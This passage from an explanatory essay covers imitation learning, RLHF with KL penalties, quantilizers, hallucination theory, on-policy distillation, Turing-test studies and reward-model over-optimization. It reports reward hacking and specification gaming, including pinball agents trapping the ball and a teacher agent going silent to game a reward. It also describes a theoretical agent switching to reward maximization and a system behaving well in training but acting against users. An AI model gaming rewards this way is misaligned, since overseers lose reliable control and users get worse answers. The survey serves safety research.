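so it grows slowly. Ziegler and colleagues let their cheerful storyteller move 10 nats from the original model, and best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 samples per response to go as far. Reinforcement learning pays the cost once, during training, and gives up the cap.

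### The missing human and the missing discriminator

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human named Hugh changes how he does a task until the machine can copy him. InstructGPT's contractors wrote good responses and ranked the model's attempts, but they didn't have to make their own responses resemble the model's.

Ranking the machine's own attempts is another way to solve part of Hugh's problem. Suppose the block-stacking robot has trained on human demonstrations and collapses the pile 90% of the time and stacks slowly 10% of the time. A rater gives 1 for a stack and 0 for a collapse. With *β* = 0.2, the formula raises slow stacking to 94%. This is possible because divergence is measured from the robot's own imperfect imitation, which already stacks slowly some of the time. If it were measured from the human, who never stacks slowly, any slow stacking would make it infinite.

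This makes the method practical but ties it less closely to human behavior. If the imitator sometimes does something no human would do, the penalty also permits that behavior, and a mistaken reward can make it common.

Christiano himself doubted exact imitation when a system has a huge number of possible actions, as a writer does. An approximate copy may lose what made the original useful. For example, a robot that roughly copies the movements for picking up a glass may not pick it up. He also noted that a model writing one piece at a time has to work out what comes next given everything so far, which can be harder than producing a whole answer. He concluded that developers needed either a better kind of imitation, such as his game with Hugh and Eva, or some reinforcement learning.

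Language-model developers chose reinforcement learning. They had less need for a discriminator to compare probabilities, because they could compute the probability a language model assigns to any text. Dividing one model's probability by another's gives the ratio that Eva was supposed to estimate from examples. However, this ratio compares the new model with the old one, whereas Eva compared a machine with a person.

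Researchers tried discriminators on text. The *‘imitation learning’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists SeqGAN, a version of the adversarial method for generating text, under 2016 and a paper titled *Language GANs Falling Short* under 2018. Next-token prediction was easier to train and became the norm.

Christiano later defended his RLHF work as a basic step researchers needed to take before studying harder problems. He expected simple versions to have problems because people find it hard to judge an action's consequences, and because a system might behave well in training and then act against its users. He also thought people overestimated RLHF's practical effect, and that imitation worked nearly as well at the time. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely popular ChatGPT. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational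 format and ease of use.

He doubted that RLHF was more dangerous than imitation for equally useful models, but he was uncertain. He apparently accepted the copycat argument for imitation, that a system trained on reward may find creative and harmful ways to earn it.

### Rewards from tests instead of people

From 2025, much of the training moved to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests, so the reward often needs no human judgement. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with this kind of reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. It used no demonstrations but kept a KL penalty.

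The penalty works much better with a pass-or-fail reward. If the reference model succeeds with probability *s*, the formula can make a successful response at most 1/*s* times as likely as before. With *s* = 1/1,000 and *β* = 0.1, the trained model would succeed about 96% of the time. It would choose among successful responses in the same proportions as the reference model, so most of its successes would be of the ordinary kind.

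Without the penalty, a model that always gives one bizarre answer scores as well as a model that gives ordinary ones, as long as the answers pass. Yet some developers have removed the penalty. ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers dropped it from DAPO, a training recipe they published in March 2025, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway.

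The penalty is more restrictive for longer outputs. Ten nats averages about 0.4 nats per token over one of Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token story continuations, but only 0.001 over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Developers can allow a larger total, but then any individual choice could change drastically.

Other researchers loosened the penalty instead of removing it. Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty but gives it less weight on tokens the original model predicts with low confidence. This worked better than the ordinary penalty on addition problems, but it doesn't help when the original model predicts a wrong token with high confidence. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) still describes KL penalties as widely used after pretraining, especially in reinforcement learning.

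The anchor can also move. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the reference is usually the model trained to follow instructions but can be an earlier stage of the reinforcement learning itself. Suppose developers train a model to its optimum, make it the new reference, and repeat with the same reward. After *k* rounds the result is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

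which is what a single round would give with a penalty *k* times weaker. Ten rounds at *β* = 1 amount to one round at *β* = 0.1, even if each round stays close to the one before.

Even without the penalty, other parts of training can limit how far the model moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, and that a common training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already discourages large changes at each step. But small changes can compound over many steps. If a response became 20% more likely in each of 50 steps, it would end up about 9,100 times as likely as at the start.

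### Agents and the return of the discriminator

Developers also train language models as agents that carry out long tasks, such as editing files and running programs until a bug is fixed. Rewarding the model only at the end removes the protection of rating each action separately, because a step that an overseer would disapprove of can still be rewarded if the final test passes.

A KL penalty can cover the whole task. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same optimum for an agent's complete sequence of steps: the original agent's probability for the sequence is multiplied by the exponential of the sequence's total reward. Like Taylor's quantilizer over whole plans, this accounts for small departures that add up over many steps. Unless the reward has a known range, however, there is still no hard cap on how much a sequence's probability can increase.

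Adversarial imitation has returned in language-model training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye and colleagues train a discriminator to tell a small model's responses from a larger model's, and use its output as the small model's reward. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai and Provilkov use a critic that compares a model's answers with expert ones, so that the model can learn to reason without an automatic test of its answers. Both methods resemble Arthur's contest with Eva, but in neither does the demonstrator adapt to the learner as Hugh does, and in Ye and colleagues' method the demonstrator is a model rather than a person.

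The human anchor is therefore strongest at the start of training. Pretraining on largely human text still determines what a model is likely to produce, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. A one-in-a-million response will probably not appear in 100,000 attempts. But each round of training changes which responses are likely, so a response that was too rare to appear at first can later become common enough to be rewarded. Without a penalty or cap tied to the original model, the starting point makes some behaviour harder to reach but doesn't limit how far training can eventually move the model.

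## What do models learn when they cannot match the human they copy?

Christiano's block-stacking robot copied the human's failures because they were the only human behaviour it could reproduce. A language model can write any sentence a person can, but it often lacks the knowledge the person would draw on to write it, so training on log probability makes it imitate badly in a different way.

### Why ignorance turns into guessing

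Suppose people who are asked for a certain person's birthday give the right date 95% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 5%. A model has learned that people answer this way but has never seen this birthday. It gets the best expected score by giving "I don't know" a probability of 5% and spreading the other 95% evenly over the 365 dates. It will then state a wrong date about 94.7% of the time, worded just as someone who knew the birthday would word the right one.

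We would prefer a model that always says "I don't know". But that model gives the right date zero probability, so its loss is infinite. Even raising the probability of "I don't know" to 50% would increase the loss by 0.49 nats per answer on average, because people don't say it that often.

Log probability measures divergence from human to machine, and measuring it from machine to human instead reverses the result. People in this example never write a wrong date, so any chance that the machine writes one makes the divergence infinite, while always saying "I don't know" gives a divergence of ln(1/0.05), about 3.0 nats. The robot that always fails has the same divergence, but here the human "failure", saying "I don't know", is the answer we want.

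Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Their proof uses the language model as a classifier. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and the test consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. If the classifier is wrong at a rate *m*, the language model's own error rate satisfies

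$$\text{error rate} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The second term is small for birthdays because they have far more wrong answers than right ones. The third, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text. Training on log probability pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a larger *δ* could improve its score just by rescaling those probabilities. So a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones has to produce false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

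For facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. That share is an estimate of how much the data has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections from this minimum, totaling about one percentage point for a billion training examples.

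Some errors come from a lack of ability rather than a missing fact. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. V3's error is closer to the robot's problem, because V3 could produce an answer of the right form without being able to count the letters.

Kalai and colleagues stress that not every system must hallucinate. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and otherwise say "I don't know". Later training could move a language model in that direction, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake.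 Under ordinary grading, guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". With *t* = 0.5, the same guess has an expected score of about −0.99.

How closely a model imitates its training text is separate from how often it is right. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true, but it could repeat Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating. The 2025 theory separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text is accurate.

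### Style without accuracy

Researchers can study imitation more closely when a weak model copies a stronger one, because they can test both. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. They used up to 150 million tokens of public conversations and other responses on a wide range of subjects.

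About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers to 255 new requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But on *Natural Questions*, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained to copy ChatGPT, which scored 31.

The LLaMA model learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on the most imitation data. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

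This fits the birthday example. If the stronger model answers questions that the weaker one can't, each of those demonstrations rewards the weaker model for answering without knowing. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training on unfamiliar knowledge can teach a model to guess. They didn't isolate this as the cause of the lower scores, which they suspected came from a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests.

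Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When the same 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions, it scored 27 on that benchmark. Copying ChatGPT broadly also made models less toxic, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. Copying style can therefore include copying useful behaviour, but a similar style is weak evidence that a model has learned the rest of what ChatGPT can do.

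### Demonstrations that suit the learner

The demonstrations in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* have to suit the learner. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that small models need different demonstrations from large ones. They trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Some solutions were short, while others included long reasoning in which the writer reconsidered earlier steps. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for models from the Qwen2.5 family.

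| Parameters in the learner | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smallest models also learned more from a small teacher than from a large one, though some of these differences were tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by about 0.7 points. The difference between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion models in the table is much too large to explain that way.

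The training mostly changed how often the learners used words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A small model may therefore learn to write as though it were checking its work, even if it can't find its mistakes. But Li and colleagues observed this change in style separately from the scores, so the change doesn't prove why the small models did worse. Knowledge of the subject also mattered, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size.

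A 3-billion-parameter model trained on one long solution for every four short ones averaged 45.9, higher than when it was trained on either kind alone. This mixture is a form of meeting halfway, because the demonstrations take account of what the learner can follow. However, the researchers chose it by comparing test scores. No demonstrator revised a solution in response to the learner, and no discriminator checked for remaining differences between them.

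A learner can also supply its own demonstrations, so that it imitates only what it has already done. If the block-stacking robot succeeds 10% of the time, developers can record 1,000 attempts, keep the 100 or so successes, and train the robot to imitate those. Language-model developers can do the same with math problems or programs by keeping the answers that pass a test.

This method keeps Hugh's rule that demonstrations must succeed, but it no longer involves Hugh. The robot might hold the pile up with its other arm, and if the test checks only whether the blocks are standing, that attempt becomes training data. Like reinforcement learning, the method also can't start if the learner never succeeds.

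Training on its own outputs can help a model preserve what it has already learned. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes training a chat model, Qwen3-8B, on internal company documents. To stop the model from losing its conversational skills, the researchers added ordinary chat responses to the training data. Responses written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved those skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B.

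### A teacher that grades the learner's attempts

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns only from a teacher model's outputs, so it sees only situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover, and its errors compound. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token of it.

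Each token's penalty is the log of the student's probability for it minus the log of the teacher's. The average penalty over the student's outputs is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

This gives the student much more detailed feedback than a single score at the end. In one example, a student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan with arithmetic alone, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalize the words that began the wrong reasoning but barely penalize the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the earlier text.

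On-policy distillation also takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment, on-policy distillation took a model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach the same score, but it based this estimate on extrapolating an earlier trend.

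On-policy distillation uses the machine-to-human direction of divergence, with a teacher model in place of the human. For the block-stacking robot, that direction favoured failing every time. Suppose the teacher stacks quickly 94.9% of the time, fails 5%, and stacks slowly 0.1%. A student that can't stack quickly scores best by keeping the teacher's ratio of failures to slow stacks, so it fails in about 98% of attempts and stacks slowly in the other 2%.

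So Christiano's warning still applies when the student can't follow the teacher's usual method. Thinking Machines Lab calls the score "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that has a high probability under the teacher. But a weak student may reach its lowest divergence mostly by reproducing the teacher's failures. In practice, developers first train the student on the teacher's outputs so that it has some chance of producing similar ones.

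That preparation may not be enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that success requires the student and teacher to have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher to offer abilities new to the student. The first condition resembles Christiano's "intersection", the set of tasks that two players can do in the same way. The student also trains on its own attempts, as Arthur does, and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade them, as Eva would. But the teacher doesn't look for a method the student could copy, as Hugh would, and the grades don't measure whether the student completed the task.

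### Passing for human

The Turing test asks whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which was the person. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the main experiments involved 126 students and 158 online participants, and that each conversation lasted five minutes.

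Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, and in 36% without that persona. In a later experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5, also with a persona, 59% of the time.

Judges would pick a perfect copy as the human only half the time, so GPT-4.5, which scored 73%, must have differed from the human participants in ways that judges noticed and misinterpreted. Anyone who learned this could identify the machine 73% of the time by reversing the judges' choices. An Eva trained on the results would do this, and GPT-4.5 would lose the 2015 game.

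In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is less common in training data. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2 and let it write its own role instructions. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This meets the usual standard for passing, but 36 games are too few to establish that the model is indistinguishable from a person, because the results are also statistically consistent with judges being right about twice as often as wrong.

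The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human, and when they did, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. Their errors therefore came partly from their methods, and a discriminator with enough practice might learn better ones.

Imitating a particular person matches the early proposals more closely, since they were meant to copy a trusted overseer. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate one of the authors, using ten years of personal messages. The author's friends and colleagues tried to tell the real person from an impersonator. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the system over a human friend who was also impersonating the author, and in 13 of 20 they chose the author over the system, but neither result is distinguishable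 from chance.

Sounding like someone is different from deciding as they would. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies in which Peng and others tested "digital twins", models given more than 500 of a person's survey answers. Across 164 measures, the twins' responses correlated only 0.20 on average with the person's own. An overseer who wanted a machine to make decisions for them would care much more about this correlation than about the machine's tone.

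These conversations also reveal little about competence. Judges mostly made small talk and took spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed for human in 23% of the five-minute games. Hugh always has to complete a task and Eva has to recognize failure, but someone chatting in a Turing test can't fail in that way.

Passing the test is even weaker evidence of safety. The effect of the persona shows that a model's humanlike manner can depend on a few lines of instructions, and different instructions could produce a different character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that the test is a game about lying for the models to play, and that they seem to be very good at it.

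## Does staying close to human text limit the harm from a flawed reward?

How much staying close to human text limits the harm from a flawed reward depends on how the model chooses among the answers a person might give. Suppose a model can answer a request in three ways. The table shows how often a reference model trained on human text gives each answer. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | True value |
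|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.001 | 5 (an error) | −10 |

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 samples from the top 10% of answers, which are exactly the good and bad ones, so it gives the bad answer 0.001/0.1, or 1%, of the time. Best-of-10 picks the bad answer whenever it appears among the ten draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, also about 1%.

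The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each base probability by *e* to the power of reward/*β*. At *β* = 1, the bad answer's probability is

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{5}}{0.9 + 0.099\,e + 0.001\,e^{5}} = \frac{0.148}{0.900 + 0.269 + 0.148} \approx 0.11.$$

At *β* = 0.5, the bad answer's term grows to 0.001*e*¹⁰, or about 22.0. The total is 23.7, so the bad answer's probability is 93%.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Bad | KL divergence from base (nats) | Average true value |
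|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| Best of 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| KL penalty, *β* = 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.49 | −0.92 |
| KL penalty, *β* = 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 6.21 | −9.28 |

At *β* = 1, the KL-penalized model stays closer to the reference model than the quantilizer or best-of-10 does, yet it gives the bad answer 11 times as often. The quantilizer and best-of-10 use only the order of the rewards, so they would behave the same if the mistaken reward were 5 million. A large enough mistaken reward can outweigh a KL penalty.

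Best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as likely, but this cap is useful only while *n* is small compared with 1/*p*, where *p* is the answer's base probability. If a bad answer has a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and the flawed reward ranks it highest, best-of-1,000 would give that answer 63% of the time. A quantilizer can use the same 1,000 draws more safely by picking at random from the best 100, which would give the bad answer about 1% of the time.

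### Early tests of quantilizers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the reward was the ordinary score, but the designer didn't want the player to collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

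Ordinary reinforcement learning agents exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, did better than these agents on every task.

The comparison with plain imitation was less encouraging. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks. Pinball had only 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games, which isn't much to learn from. The paper also describes its quantilizers inconsistently, with *q* between 0.125 and 0.5 in the methods but as low as 0.01 in the results.

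The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that an action can do only a limited amount of good that the reward doesn't count. Only the pinball task met this condition, and the method did best on a different task, where it had no guarantee. Carey also proved that if the uncounted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any selection by reward could lose the uncounted benefits that make up for the uncounted harms a demonstrator causes, as in Taylor's butterfly-effect example.

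### When a higher score means worse answers

Measuring over-optimization in language models is expensive because someone has to judge the true quality of a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

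The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. They fitted the best-of-*n* formula to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted what happened up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats from the start.

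By these formulas, best-of-*n* loses all its improvement at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. If best-of-*n* peaked at 2 nats, which takes about 19 samples, it would lose all its improvement at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100. The compute needed for the extra samples limits how far best-of-*n* can go past its peak, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

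Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve similar optimization, so an amount of divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

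Their judge was a language model, so the experiment measures how well one model stands in for another, not for a person. *Direct alignment* methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The right stopping point also depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how developers should set the KL limit as the number of comparisons grows.

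### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail to limit the harm from a reward that is accurate almost everywhere if the reward's rare errors are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso made this precise in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) using *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Incomes and stock-market returns are common examples.

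Suppose a model usually behaves normally but, with probability 10/*t*, gives an answer whose reward is above some high threshold *t*. Its average reward then goes up by about 10 or more. The table shows how far the model has to move from the reference model to do this, under two assumptions about the reference model's rewards. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³, and in the light-tailed case it is *e*⁻ᵗ.

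| Threshold *t* | How often the model must exceed it | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The same gain always takes about 10 nats of KL divergence when the reward has light tails, but it can take almost none when the tails are heavy, because the model can produce rarer answers with more extreme rewards. If those rewards are errors, the model's true quality barely changes, however high its average reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a model exists for any heavy-tailed reward and any KL limit above zero.

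They don't claim that training will necessarily find it. In their analysis, if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can still rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Switching to a reward threshold doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and a system accepts only answers with a very high reward, nearly every accepted answer scores that high because of a huge error. Average quality then falls back to the reference model's. A quantilizer with a very small *q* would have the same problem, although its cap would still limit any hidden harm.

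Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

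So heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed, unless OpenAI's reward models differ from these two. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero, but the highest rewards still go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, so selecting strongly for reward does no better than imitation.

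Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. But if the real stakes are heavy-tailed, a capped reward misrepresents them. In stock trading, for example, it would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same score.

### Close to the model, far from the person

All these methods measure closeness to a reference model, which only approximates the people it learned from. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference between the model and the people undermines the KL penalty.

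Suppose a person never performs some harmful act, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it has too little evidence to rule it out. A trained agent that also performs the act one time in 1,000 can have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. A hard cap has the same weakness. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can make an act up to ten times as likely as the imitator does, so it could perform this one 1% of the time, even though ten times the person's own rate is still zero.

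Cohen and colleagues expected this to matter most in unfamiliar situations. Their argument uses an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could describe a person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that matches the person's behaviour so far, another behaves identically until some new event, then switches to maximizing reward. Both programs fit the data equally well because the event hasn't happened yet.

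If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the switching program has about a millionth of the weight of the original, so the imitator assigns the switch at least roughly that probability. An agent can make the switch certain with a KL divergence of about 13.9 nats from the imitator, and can then keep maximizing reward without increasing the divergence. More training data helps very slowly, because some simple events still won't have happened.

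No real model works through every possible program, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the reward. A hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over the whole 256-token conversation.

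With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing as the teacher. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its limit on the first few silences, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence too, but not as far. GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

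Ten nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 event into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student in this way, so they concluded that the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour. They didn't measure that distance directly. The experiment had only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

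Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment did not involve an agent seizing control of its reward. But the result supports the central point that an imitator can give a fair amount of probability to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that reinforcement learning can find that behaviour.

Their proposed solution is a more cautious imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an act probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

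As long as one of the models is correct, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. A KL limit measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the person. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the imitator because nobody knew how to build a practical version for a language model. The imitator would also keep interrupting people for help, although less often as it learned.

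### Choosing from thousands of answers

Researchers have since studied how to draw many answers without giving rare errors more chances to win. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connected the damage to the average squared error *ε*² of the reward model on ordinary answers. Because of the cap on best-of-*n*, the average squared error on its chosen answers is at most *nε*². The average error is then at most

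$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.02, the limit is 0.2 for 100 answers. For 2,500 answers it is 1, which is already the largest possible loss. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

Their alternative makes an answer's probability grow in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

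where *λ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three answers, setting *β* to 0.1 gives the good answer 95% of the time and the bad one 5%. No KL penalty comes close to this, because no value of *β* in the exponential formula gives the good answer more than about 21% of the time. The quantilizer does better still, with 1% bad answers, and its cap doesn't depend on the highest possible reward.

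Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-*n* using 8,192 sampled answers per question. The table shows how each method changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The margins of error are about one point.

| Reward model's parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Straight-line method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
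| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The weakest reward model made best-of-8,192 worse than no selection. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-8,192 worked about as well as the new, safer method, so heavy selection can do little harm on questions like these when the reward model is good. The comparison also favours that method somewhat, because Huang and colleagues reported its best setting of *β*.

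In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied soft best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher rewards. This is closer to a quantilizer because the top-scoring answer isn't always chosen. In an artificial test, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between reward and quality for the top 5%. With the best degree of randomness, soft best-of-*n* achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once it drew 50 or more answers.

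They repeated the test with reward models of about 44 million parameters that had learned from another model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When true quality rose and then fell, the soft method could stay at the peak. When the reward model was consistently misleading, the best setting was to ignore it and imitate the reference model. But to find the right setting, developers need true quality scores for a sample of answers, which they usually lack.

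Khalaf and colleagues based their theory on percentiles instead of raw rewards. This also gives a KL penalty a cap. If a reward is an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1, the exponential formula can make an answer at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})}$$

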